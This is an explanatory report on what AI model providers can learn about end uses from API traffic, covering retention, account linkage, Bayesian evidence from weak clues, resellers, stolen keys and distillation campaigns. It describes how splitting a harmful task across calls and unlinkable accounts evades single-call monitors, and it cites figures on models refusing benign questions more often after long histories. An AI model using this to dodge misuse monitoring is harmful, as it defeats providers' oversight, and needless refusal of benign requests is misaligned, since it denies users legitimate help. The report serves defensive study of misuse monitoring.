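# What AI providers can and cannot know about end uses when work is split into many small API calls

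## What a provider receives when software calls its model

An application programming interface (API) is a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets an answer back. Companies that run large AI models sell access to them through APIs, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and Anthropic with its Claude models, and thousands of other companies build products on these models. The provider is the company that runs the model, and the customer is the organisation or developer whose account sends the requests. One request and its answer make up one API call. A job such as reviewing a contract may take a single call or several hundred, and the customer's own software combines the answers.

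The provider handles every one of those calls but may still not know the end use, meaning what the combined answers are used for. How much it can know depends first on what reaches its servers.

### The request and the answer

The smallest example request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* contains the name of a model, a cap on the length of the answer, and a list of messages, here just the greeting "Hello, Claude". The reply contains an identifier, the text of the answer, the reason the model stopped, and a count of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text. The request used 12 tokens and the answer 6. In working software, customers usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "answer in French" or "act as the help desk for this product". They may also attach images, files, and definitions of tools, such as a database search, that the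 model can ask to use.

The model is stateless, which means it keeps no memory of an exchange after it answers. TDWI's *How AI APIs Work* explains that the customer's application has to store the conversation and include it in the next request. A ten-turn conversation therefore reaches the provider as ten requests, and the last one contains everything before it. *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (Ronacher, 2025) points out that the total sent grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a ten-turn conversation is 5,000 tokens long, but the customer sends 27,500 tokens in total (500 + 1,000 + … + 5,000).

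The history in a request is also only the customer's version. Anthropic lets developers write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so a request can include answers that the model never gave. The customer does not have to resend the history, either. If the next piece of work does not need it, the software leaves it out, and the text of the new request contains no trace of the earlier one.

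Although the model is stateless, the company that runs it may keep a good deal of data. Pocock overstates the case in *Model provider request*, a glossary entry for programmers, by writing that the provider keeps nothing between requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers. Providers also offer to store the conversation, so that the customer sends only the new message and a pointer to the old ones. OpenAI saves responses in its newer interface for 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Google's *Interactions API* stores them by default for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. In Anthropic's version, still in beta, the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. A customer who uses these features gives the provider a series of calls that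 are already linked. Other customers keep the history themselves, and some arrange zero data retention, under which the provider commits not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request.

### What arrives alongside the text

Every request to Anthropic must include an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Each key belongs to one workspace, a subdivision that a customer can set up for a team or project. So the provider knows which organisation is calling and often which part of it.

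The provider also knows when a customer calls the model, how much the customer uses, and which model it is. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, which lets customers check their own usage, breaks token counts down by key, workspace, model, service tier and processing region, at intervals as short as one minute, so Anthropic's own records must be at least that detailed. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from the content of prompts. This category also includes the schemas for structured output, which are templates customers use to specify what fields an answer must have. The field names can reveal something about the job even when the prompt isn't kept.

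Each call comes from a network address, which for business software is usually that of the customer's server or the cloud data centre that hosts it. The person using the software may be in another country, and the provider never receives that person's address.

The provider's records are weakest on the end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a username or email address that the customer has scrambled into a code, which stays the same for each person without revealing who they are. Without it, a provider can't easily distinguish a thousand people using one key from one person making many requests. How much the provider can learn by combining the signals it does have is a separate, harder question.

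### One agent turn, and who holds the plan

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools until it finishes a task. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps. The customer's software sends the model the user's message and the tool definitions. The model cannot run the tools itself, so it returns a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool and sends the result back in a new call, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

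Pocock describes a case in which a programmer types "fix the failing test" and the software makes six calls to the model, each resending everything before it. In response to the first five, the model asks in turn to run the tests, read the test file, read the source file, edit the source file and run the tests again. In response to the sixth, it reports that the tests pass.

For a provider trying to understand the work, this is close to the best case. The sixth request contains the programmer's instruction, both files and the edit, in order, and a reader of that one request could say what the session was about. Some things stay outside even here. The model receives the description of a tool and the result it returned, never the customer's code behind it. (A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and there the provider handles the query and the result directly.)

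Larger jobs need software, called an orchestrator, to divide the task, send out the calls and combine the answers. The orchestrator runs on the customer's side of the connection, but it may use a model to make decisions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent writes a plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, each with its own context (the text available to the model). The plan is part of the lead agent's context, so it passes through the provider's servers.

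The orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. Anthropic's documentation for workflows in its programming tool, Claude Code, distinguishes the two cases by "who holds the plan". When Claude coordinates subagents directly, it decides turn by turn what to do next, and every result goes into a context window. A workflow script instead keeps the loop, the branching and the intermediate results in its own variables. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, such scripts run tens to hundreds of subagents in one session.

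In Claude Code, Claude writes the script from the user's description, so the provider has received the plan at least once. When a company's engineers write the script themselves, the plan is a file on the company's own machine, perhaps twenty lines long, that requests a summary of each document in a folder and then pastes the summaries into a memo. The company doesn't need to send that file to the provider, which receives the documents one at a time.

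### The parties in between

An API call often serves someone other than the customer whose key it uses. *Who holds the keys?*, by the lawyer Webber, describes a common arrangement in which an organisation buys an AI feature from a software developer. The organisation's prompts go to the developer's platform, which forwards them to the API provider under the developer's own key, and the answers return by the same route. The provider has a contract with the developer and may never have heard of the organisation or its staff.

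Requests may also pass through a reseller. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, warns its customers that requests without a user field all reach the provider under a single identity, so one end user's misbehaviour can get the whole account blocked. If a request includes the field and the provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends only a scrambled version of the value.

When customers use a model through a cloud platform, the model's developer may not receive their calls. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Claude and other models through a service named Bedrock, and runs them in accounts that only its own team controls. AWS's *Data protection* states that the companies that made the models have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but AWS's *Data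 retention* explains that AWS may do the reviewing and that the content does not go to Anthropic. Customers can instead use the service described in Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, which Anthropic operates itself. Whether Anthropic receives a prompt therefore depends on which of these services the customer uses, even if the Claude model is the same. This report treats AWS as the provider on Bedrock, since AWS runs the model and answers the calls.

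### Why customers split work

Developers split work into many calls partly to save money. Each request in a conversation carries the whole history, so ten unrelated questions of 500 tokens use 5,000 input tokens as separate calls and 27,500 as one conversation, not counting the answers. Discounts for repeated text narrow the difference in price. Anthropic also takes 50 percent off requests that customers submit in batches. Once a job is split, developers can send the easy pieces to a cheaper model, and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* mentions that a workflow can pick the model for each agent.

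Splitting does not always save money, however. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, but they were faster and gave better answers. Starting three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. On an internal Anthropic test, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Those models date from 2025 and the test was internal, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The reasons for the gap depend less on the particular models. Each subagent's context holds only its own part of the problem, and together the subagents can read more than fits into one context. Anthropic also reported that the method suited coding less well than research, because fewer parts of a coding task can run in parallel.

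Reliability is another reason to split work into many calls. If one call out of two hundred fails, the software can repeat that call and keep the other results. Separate agents can also check each other's findings, which works better if the checker has not read the first agent's reasoning.

A customer may also use redaction to limit what the provider sees. *P2Skill* (2026), a research system that divides work between a cloud model and a small model on the customer's side, splits an input into subtasks when necessary and lists the private facts in each: names, family relationships, dates tied to a person, and health or financial details. It marks a subtask as private if it contains any such fact or if there is doubt. A second step determines which subtasks the local model can complete reliably. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a cloud model draws up a plan from an abstract description of the customer's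 files, while local software keeps the real files and carries out the plan. The provider therefore sees the plan without the particulars, the reverse of what it saw with the hand-written script.

*PlanTwin* classes the cloud model as "untrusted", a normal assumption in security engineering that does not suggest bad intent. A provider should expect many small, disconnected calls from a competent customer who watches costs and has confidential data to protect.

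### Forty calls about a takeover

Suppose a company is preparing a bid to buy a publicly traded competitor. It has to keep the plan secret because a leak would move the share price. A script on the company's own server divides the finance team's background reading into 40 API calls. One is for a summary of the competitor's annual filing, another for a translation of a clause in a supply contract, and another for a check on whether the figures in a table add up. No prompt mentions a bid. The script then combines the 40 answers into a memo for the board.

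Four of the 40 entries in the provider's log might look like this. The values are invented, but the fields are based on those Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

| Time | Key and workspace | Model | Tokens in / out | Content of the request | Classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | key 7, Finance | large | 61,400 / 820 | Summarise this annual filing | no flag |
| 14:02:12 | key 7, Finance | small | 430 / 410 | Translate this clause into English | no flag |
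| 14:02:12 | key 7, Finance | small | 2,150 / 60 | Check the totals in this table | no flag |
| 14:09:40 | key 7, Finance | large | 18,900 / 540 | List these loans and their due dates | no flag |

For each row, under default settings, the provider would also hold the full text of the document and the answer for a limited time. It would have the company's name and billing details from the account, and the server's address. It would also have the competitor's name, which appears on the first page of the filing. The usage report gives only a few totals for the afternoon. Anthropic's report shows token counts for the period, which the customer can group by key, workspace and model.

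The log contains neither the script's list of 40 tasks nor the memo. If the company had bought its document reading from a legal-software firm, the account name would be that firm's, and the 40 rows would be mixed in with rows from that firm's other clients. If the calls had gone to Claude through Bedrock, AWS would hold any log, and Anthropic would have none of the rows.

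## Why a single call says little about its purpose

Someone could read every row of the takeover log, describe each one accurately, and still not learn that the company was preparing a bid. "What the call is for" can mean several things, and a provider can see some of them much better than others.

### Content, task, purpose and end use

The content of a call is the text and files in the request, plus the answer. The local task is the job the customer wants the model to do in that call, such as translating a clause. The purpose is why somebody wants the job done. The end use is what people finally do with the combined answers.

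A provider that has the content can nearly always work out the local task, because the model needs the same information to do it. But the provider has to infer the purpose, and the end use may not exist yet. In the takeover example, the finance team wants the memo to prepare a bid. The board may read it, decide against bidding, and use it to negotiate a supply deal with the competitor. A provider that correctly guessed the finance team's purpose at 14:02 would then be wrong about the end use. People working on the same job can also have different purposes. The engineer who wrote the script, for example, may only have wanted to save the finance team a week of reading.

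Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the company describes how it wants its models to behave, distinguishes in a similar way between a person's "immediate desires" and "final goals". Someone who asks for help with one bug, for instance, probably wants the whole program to work. That goal is easy to guess because nearly everyone who makes the request shares it. Other ordinary requests come from people who want quite different things:

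| Request | Local task | Who might send it, and why | End use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put these 200 names and addresses in a spreadsheet | Reformat a list | A couple planning a wedding; a charity raising money; a firm looking for customers | Invitations, appeal letters or sales visits |
| Explain the notice period in this lease | Explain a contract term | A tenant who wants to leave; a landlord who wants the flat back; a law student | A move, an eviction or an exam answer |
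| Translate this clause into English (from the takeover log) | Translate a passage | A bidder valuing a competitor; a supplier checking its own terms | A takeover bid or a new contract |

The tenant and the landlord may send the same lease with the same question. Their interests are opposed, but the same answer serves both.

### The argument from shared components

The difficulty becomes serious when some of the people sending a request mean harm. The argument that a provider can't pick them out from one call goes like this:

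1. Legitimate and harmful projects have some components in common.
2. A request for one of these components reads the same in both kinds of project.
3. So no classifier that receives only this request can separate the two.

If a harmful request and a legitimate one have identical text, neither a classifier nor a human expert can tell them apart from the text alone. A classifier gives both the same score or, if it has a random element, flags both equally often. On these requests, its recall (the share of real misuse it catches) therefore equals its false positive rate (the share of legitimate activity it wrongly flags). To catch 30% of the harmful requests, it would have to flag 30% of the legitimate ones.

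*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that whether some requests are harmful depends on who is asking and why, and calls these requests "grey-zone". A safety system that reads only a request's content will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones, and adjusting it to reduce one error increases the other.

Since the provider can't tell the senders apart, it has to choose one response for all of them. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. Most of them are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Other tasks could do so much damage that Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause harm. Declining limits harm without requiring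 the provider to know anyone's purpose, but it also denies help to legitimate senders.

OpenAI's researchers took a similar approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They found that training a model to refuse based on the intent implied in a prompt is brittle, particularly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be fine but a detailed one dangerous. Their training method judges the safety of the answer instead. The model must then decide how much detail is too much, and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle such requests, concludes that keeping an answer abstract is not a reliable safeguard.

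### Where the premises fail

Summaries, translations and arithmetic turn up in almost every kind of project, so a request for one reveals little about its purpose. Other components are rare outside one field, and a request for one of those may be good evidence by itself. Wybitul suggests that experts could break dangerous subjects into components and rate each by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since its schedules list precursor chemicals as well as the weapons made from them. Wybitul also allows that some harmful knowledge may divide entirely into parts that harmless work needs, in which case rating the parts would not help.

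Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, formally define a split task as a series of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish a harmful intent *h*, while none of them does so alone. A request that does not accomplish *h* alone can still look very odd. In the transcripts they built to test monitors, they marked where the AI agent first commits to anything harmful and where it carries out the overall goal. For split tasks, the median gap between these points was 10 messages. The transcripts are simulated, but they suggest that a revealing step often comes well before the last one.

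The second premise is false whenever the wording reveals the purpose. In Anthropic's example, Claude should answer a question about how to whittle a knife, but not if the person adds that they want to kill their sister. Few people state their purpose so openly, but their requests can still contain fainter signs of it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parts of one hidden task tend to share subtle features even when someone has disguised each part, but finding those features requires comparing many requests.

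Some customers also state their purpose, usually in the system prompt. A hospital supplier might tell the model that it is working with intensive-care staff, and any single call that includes this instruction can then be quite informative. Others give instructions without reasons. Anthropic describes an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Anthropic wants Claude to follow such instructions as a new employee would. The takeover script can run without a system prompt.

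A stated purpose may also be false. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves, and Wybitul notes that anyone trying to mislead the system can invent context. If harmful and legitimate customers include the same reassuring sentence equally often, it doesn't help the provider tell them apart. Anthropic still gives some weight to unverified reasons, partly because a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

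For requests that remain ambiguous, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the company's models to consider the context, including the user's history if available, and to assume positive intent. A lone call comes with no history, so the model has to rely mostly on the assumption of positive intent. That assumption will usually be correct, because most people who send ordinary requests have harmless reasons.

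### How weak clues add up

Most calls probably fall between the extremes. They are slightly more likely to appear in one kind of project than in another, and Bayes' rule determines how much a provider can learn from them.

Suppose an observer wants to know which customers are preparing a takeover bid. The numbers here are invented. One in 10,000 customers who send in company documents is preparing a bid, and this is the prior, the probability before the observer reads any calls. Requests to list a company's loans make up 3% of the calls in bid projects and 2% of the calls in all other projects. Such a request is then 1.5 times likelier if there is a bid, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. If the observer reads *n* calls with that ratio, and each is independent evidence, then:

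odds of a bid after *n* calls = odds before × 1.5ⁿ

The odds of a bid start at 1 to 9,999. One call raises them to 1.5 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.015%. An observer who announced a bid on that basis would be wrong 6,666 times for every time they were right. Twenty calls raise the odds to about 3,325 to 9,999, a probability of about 25%.

| What the observer has | Probability of a bid |
|---|---|
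| No calls | 0.01% |
| 1 call, ratio 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 linked, independent calls, ratio 1.5 | 0.57% |
| 20 linked, independent calls, ratio 1.5 | 25% |
| 30 linked, independent calls, ratio 1.5 | 95% |
| 20 linked calls, ratio 1 | 0.01% |
| 20 linked calls worth only 5 independent ones | 0.08% |
| 20 calls that the observer can't link | 0.015% for each |

Nearly all of the increase comes late in the series. Even at 25%, three out of four such customers are doing something else, so the figure might justify a closer look but hardly justifies closing an account. The figure depends heavily on the low prior. Misuse is rare in real traffic, as Pramod and colleagues note, although it is common in the benchmarks researchers build to study it.

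If each call is equally likely under two purposes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer learns nothing about which purpose is the real one from 20 calls or from 2,000. The ratio depends on which purposes are compared. Among all customers who send in company documents, asking for a list of a competitor's loans is slight evidence of a bid. But a bank deciding whether to lend to that competitor would want the same list, perhaps more than a bidder would. The observer could become sure that the customer was either a bidder or a lender and still have no idea which.

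Assuming that all 20 calls favor the purpose of concern also overstates the evidence, because real projects include calls that are less likely under that purpose, which lower the odds. If 12 of the 20 calls had a ratio of 1.5 and the other eight were equally strong evidence against a bid, only four calls' worth of evidence would remain, and the probability would be 0.05%.

Calls are independent if, once the observer knows whether there is a bid, one call doesn't help predict the next. Scripts often break this condition. If a script asks the same question about 20 loan documents, the first call makes the other 19 almost certain, whether or not there is a bid. In the extreme case, all 20 calls provide only as much evidence as one, and the correct probability of a bid is 0.015%. An observer who multiplied the ratios anyway would get 25% and suspect many innocent customers.

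The calculation also requires the observer to know that the calls belong together. If the 20 calls arrive through 20 unrelated accounts, the observer sees 20 customers, each with a probability of 0.015%, even though the records contain all the evidence. Linking half of the calls raises the probability to 0.57%. Linking calls from different people doesn't help, because the combined probability doesn't apply to any of them.

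Both OpenAI and Anthropic now argue that some risks are visible only across multiple calls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that its existing checks for zero-retention customers run on each interaction separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an Anthropic risk report that calls 30-day retention essential for detecting "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Both companies were defending product decisions, but Anthropic's statement is somewhat more persuasive because the company expected its decision to be unpopular with customers and bad for business.

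### Jailbreaks and long conversations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines jailbreaking as using prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content, and lists it separately from breaking a harmful task into steps. A successful jailbreak puts prohibited content in the answer, where a good enough check of that one call could find it. When someone asks for a component that harmful and harmless tasks share, the provider would give the same answer to almost anyone, so that check would find nothing prohibited.

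Wybitul therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks as a different problem. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would give the tenant and the landlord the same explanation of their lease. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that the parts of split tasks, viewed one at a time, were much harder to tell from benign requests than jailbreaks were.

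In a long conversation, the latest request normally contains everything before it, so even a single-call monitor, which judges each request by itself, can see how the work developed. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a history affects the models' own willingness to help. It tested eight models on 75 real cybersecurity questions, a third of them benign, a third ambiguous and a third high-risk. Each question was asked directly, and then again within a conversation that went through the task in stages with the original question still in view. The models complied in 74.2% of cases when asked directly and in 57.2% after the staged conversation. Six of the eight models became less willing to help, and two became more willing.

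Some of the refusals clearly drew on the history. Among responses that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The history also made the models more cautious toward people with good reasons for asking, though the effect was larger for riskier questions. Compliance with benign questions fell by 9.5 percentage points, from 199 out of 200 to 180 out of 200. For ambiguous and high-risk questions together, the published totals imply a drop of about 21 points, from 61.5% to 40.8%.

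Conversation history could also mislead a model. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, Yang and colleagues invented the model's earlier replies. Depending on what those replies said, compliance fell from 75.3% to as low as 57.8% or rose to as high as 81.0%. A provider can also read only the history that the customer chooses to send, and the takeover script sends none.

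## Which calls belong together

Linkage is the provider's ability to tell that separate calls belong to one person or task. Within a conversation, this takes no effort because each request usually includes the earlier messages. The provider has to link the takeover script's 40 calls some other way.

The provider can sort calls at the account level by key, workspace and organisation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents to the people who run them, relies on this. Linking several accounts to one owner takes inference, because the accounts may have nothing obvious in common. Different providers keep separate logs, and none can link calls across them without outside help.

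Research on monitoring often links calls only within a single account. *Magnet* (2026), a proposed system for detecting misuse across sessions, collects activity under one user ID and assumes that nobody spreads work over several IDs. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also assumes a stable identifier, but notes that each additional account takes work to set up and may need its own means of payment.

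### Who holds the answers

Sorting calls by account, even perfectly, shows only who is paying for them, while the end use depends on who ends up with the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "linkable group" from an "access coalition". A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can associate under its account and metadata rules. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives, whatever their source, and it can be larger or smaller than a linkable group.

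Suppose the bidder's finance team uses the company's account, its outside lawyers use their own, and a translation agency uses a third. All the answers go into one memo for the board, so one coalition is split across three linkable groups. Firms often split their calls this way without trying to hide anything, for example when a subsidiary opens its own account or a department buys access through a cloud platform.

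A reseller, by contrast, can send many customers' calls under one credential. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) examined five open-source programs for relaying requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. A large relay could hardly do so with Anthropic, which allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. OpenRouter reports 10 million users, and a relay of that size with a single Anthropic organisation would have an average of 100,000 users per workspace.

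Most of these people have probably never heard of one another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appear in 187 research papers. The researchers who used them presumably just wanted access to a model.

A provider that treats each group of calls it can link as one actor can make two errors. It may split one actor's calls across several groups, leaving too little evidence in each, which lowers recall. It may also combine many actors' calls in one group, so that unrelated harmless requests look like parts of a single project, which raises the false positive rate.

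### Linking signals and their errors

Every signal that a provider might use to link calls is open to both errors.

| Signal | What a match supports | How it can divide one actor | How it can merge many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key | One organisation pays for the calls | A firm has several accounts | A reseller's customers share one |
| End-user identifier | One person uses the product | The customer's software changes the code | The customer sends one code for everybody |
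| Payment method | The accounts have a common owner or budget | Each department has its own card | An agency pays for all its clients |
| Network address | The calls come through one server, office or intermediary | The software runs in several data centres | Strangers share an address |
| Timing | One program sends the calls | The work takes several weeks | Unrelated jobs all start at midnight |
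| Similar text | The calls share a template, document or tool | The parts of the task differ | Strangers use the same tool |

The customer controls some of the information that links calls to each other. OpenRouter advises developers to give each end user a stable identifier and to avoid random strings that change between requests. A developer who uses changing strings anyway makes one person's calls appear to come from many users.

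The merging error measurably harms people who share a network address. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied visitors to websites that use the network company Cloudflare. Internet providers that are short of addresses may put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one. Cloudflare's customers limit traffic from these shared addresses three times more often than from others, even though automated requests make up about the same share of traffic at the median, 4.8% against 4.7%. This mainly affects users in developing regions, particularly Africa. API calls usually come from servers, so the figures don't apply to them directly, but a provider makes the same error if it treats many customers' calls as one customer's because they leave through the same proxy. It can reduce the error by identifying shared addresses. The paper's classifier sorted addresses into single-subscriber,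 internet-provider-shared, and VPN or proxy with 98% accuracy.

Similar text can mislead in much the same way. Coding tools begin each request with a long set of standing instructions. In the 17 examples from three tools that *KeyPooling* examined, between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens were the same for every user. Two strangers fixing unrelated bugs may therefore send requests that are mostly identical. A provider can strip out openings it recognises, but the dividing error is harder to repair. The filing summary and the clause translation in the takeover log share almost no words, because parts of a divided task tend to complement each other rather than repeat.

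A provider with a million accounts also has about 500 billion pairs to check for links. If a test wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a million, it would still produce about 500,000 false links. A second test that wrongly matched one pair in a thousand would cut these to about 500 if its errors were independent of the first test's. The errors often aren't independent with resellers, because one reseller's accounts may share a payment method, a server and a schedule. A match on all three then shows only that the same reseller runs the accounts.

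Links between accounts can help a provider identify related calls, but they can also group unrelated ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked the accounts that served one of them, DeepSeek. But intermediaries ran many of the accounts, and one managed more than 20,000 at once in traffic that also included unrelated customers' requests.

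Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, an account that looked like one researcher's was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that links accounts can therefore correctly identify an intermediary without learning which customer's work the requests belong to.

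### Stolen credentials

If somebody steals a customer's key, the provider can still tell which account made a call but may misidentify who made it. Thieves take keys from infected computers and carelessly published code, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Many of the keys go to resale services, whose buyers are often developers looking for cheap access. The victim's log may then contain the work of many strangers alongside the victim's own. Malware can also copy a logged-in session, so the thief doesn't need the password, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026).

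Anthropic lists "cover" among the things a thief gains by stealing API keys, because the records point to the keys' legitimate owner. One politically motivated hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys. A provider that assumed the account holder made the calls would blame the victim, and closing the account would cut off the victim's business.

A provider can look for a change in how the account is used, such as a jump in volume or a new kind of work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes stolen business credentials as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The owner has the advantage of being able to check which calls it made, but it may not look until the bill arrives. Unit 42 has handled thefts in which charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the activity.

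### Two worlds with the same log

Even if no key is stolen and the provider sorts every call by account without error, its log may not show whether calls from different accounts belong together. Suppose three accounts send one request each on the same afternoon. The first asks for a summary of a company's annual filing, the second for a translation of a clause in one of the company's supply contracts, and the third for a list of its loans. The accounts could belong to three advisers to a bidder, who combine the answers in a memo, or to a student, a supplier and a bank who have no contact with each other. The provider's log would be identical in either case.

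Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that no monitor working from this log can tell which world it is in. The argument goes through the requests in order:

1. Fix the log, and also fix any random choices that the monitor makes.
2. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decision to allow or block.
3. That decision joins the history, which is still the same in both worlds. The second decision must then be the same too, and so must every later one.
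4. If the monitor allows all three requests, one party holds the complete set of answers in the first world, and nobody does in the second.

A monitor could prevent the memo in both worlds by blocking everything, but that wouldn't show whether there was going to be one.

If the log is equally likely whether or not somebody is pooling the answers, more analysis of it won't help the provider tell which is happening. Let *S* be anything the provider computes from the log, such as a classifier score, a summary, a measure of similarity or the model's own draft answer. *S* depends only on the log and perhaps on chance unrelated to what happens to the answers afterwards. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whatever the value of *S*, so even a better classifier would leave the odds of pooling unchanged.

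The experiments in the same paper support this. Sun, Zhao and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole but will help with in parts, and gathered 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They then tested eight ways of scoring requests, measuring the chance that a score ranks a random request of one kind above a random request of another, so 0.5 is guessing. Five of the eight distinguished requests for these parts from ordinary traffic, at 0.97 to 0.99. But none could reliably tell whether a part was for a harmful task or a harmless one. On that comparison all eight came out between 0.49 and 0.54, after the researchers removed a stock opening that had given the harmless requests away.

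Grouping calls helps when ordinary customers are recognisable. In a version of the test that allowed one attempt per request, an ideal monitor could stop every harmful task by refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same parts, as long as those requests came from stable, familiar groups. If they all came from newcomers, it had to refuse 17.5%. Being wary of newcomers therefore causes few false refusals only when few honest customers are new. Against determined attackers, none of the ten defences in the study combined reliable protection with few false refusals.

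To get past the limits of the log, a provider needs evidence from outside it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, reputation, payment, and credentials that vouch for a person without naming them. They also mention trusted reports of what happened afterwards and evidence of who received the answers. A provider can instead limit what anyone could do with the answers, for example by restricting tools or running code only in a closed environment. All of these measures make access somewhat harder for honest users.

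### How often real traffic comes close

The proof shows that two different situations can produce the same log, but not that they are equally common. A student, a supplier and a bank will rarely ask about the same small company within the same hour, while three advisers with a deadline often will. If that overlap is 50 times likelier when somebody is pooling the answers than when nobody is (a likelihood ratio of 50), the log is useful evidence of pooling.

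Sun, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that accounts, timing and similarities between requests can reveal a coalition, and their ideal monitor can use all such correlations. Their experiments deliberately make the harmful and harmless requests interchangeable to isolate the hard case. The tasks are synthetic, and public collections of AI traffic don't record who combined the answers, so nobody can yet tell from such data how often real traffic comes close to the limit.

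The distillation campaigns are the best evidence that it often doesn't. Anthropic traced thousands of accounts to particular companies with what it calls high confidence. But those campaigns ranged from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges, and that much repetition gives correlations many chances to appear. Forty calls through three accounts would give far fewer. Anthropic can also report only the campaigns it found.

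Some of Anthropic's evidence also came from outside the log. Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and checked the timing of MiniMax's activity against that company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The proof allows for independent evidence of this kind.

### Calls divided among providers

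Suppose the takeover script sends the filings to Anthropic, the translations to Google and the arithmetic to OpenAI, because each model is the best value for that job. Even if each company linked its own share of the 40 calls perfectly, it would have no record of the rest. When one provider handles every call, its log may contain the evidence a better method would need to link them, but here most of that evidence is in other companies' logs.

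Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI characters as real people. Claude wrote the characters' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid staff and checked photos, and an image model made the portraits. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money from it was visible in any single exchange. It shared its findings with the other providers.

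An intermediary may see more of a customer's calls than any single model provider does. A relay such as OpenRouter, or a cloud platform that hosts several companies' models, can handle a customer's calls to all of those companies' models, but only the calls the customer sends through it.

Providers can also share information with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use it to share information about attempts to copy their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says its members have voluntarily agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The threat information can include details of suspected actors and technical indicators.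 The forum designed the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and it plans to try including AI companies that are not members.

This can help a good deal, but only after one company suspects something. An address or payment detail that means little to Google may match an account that Anthropic has already investigated, and the two companies can then confirm what each had only half suspected. The providers would need a common customer identifier or pooled logs to discover that harmless-looking calls at three companies belong together, and the agreement covers neither. Google would have no reason to mention a translated contract clause to anyone, because it is not a threat indicator.

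## Monitors that look across calls

Once a provider has linked some calls, it uses automated monitors to read them, because no staff could read millions of conversations. The monitors score the traffic and either refuse a request or alert a reviewer when a score passes a threshold. A monitor checks for kinds of misuse its designers anticipated, rather than working out a customer's end use from scratch. How many of these kinds it detects depends partly on how much of the traffic it analyzes together.

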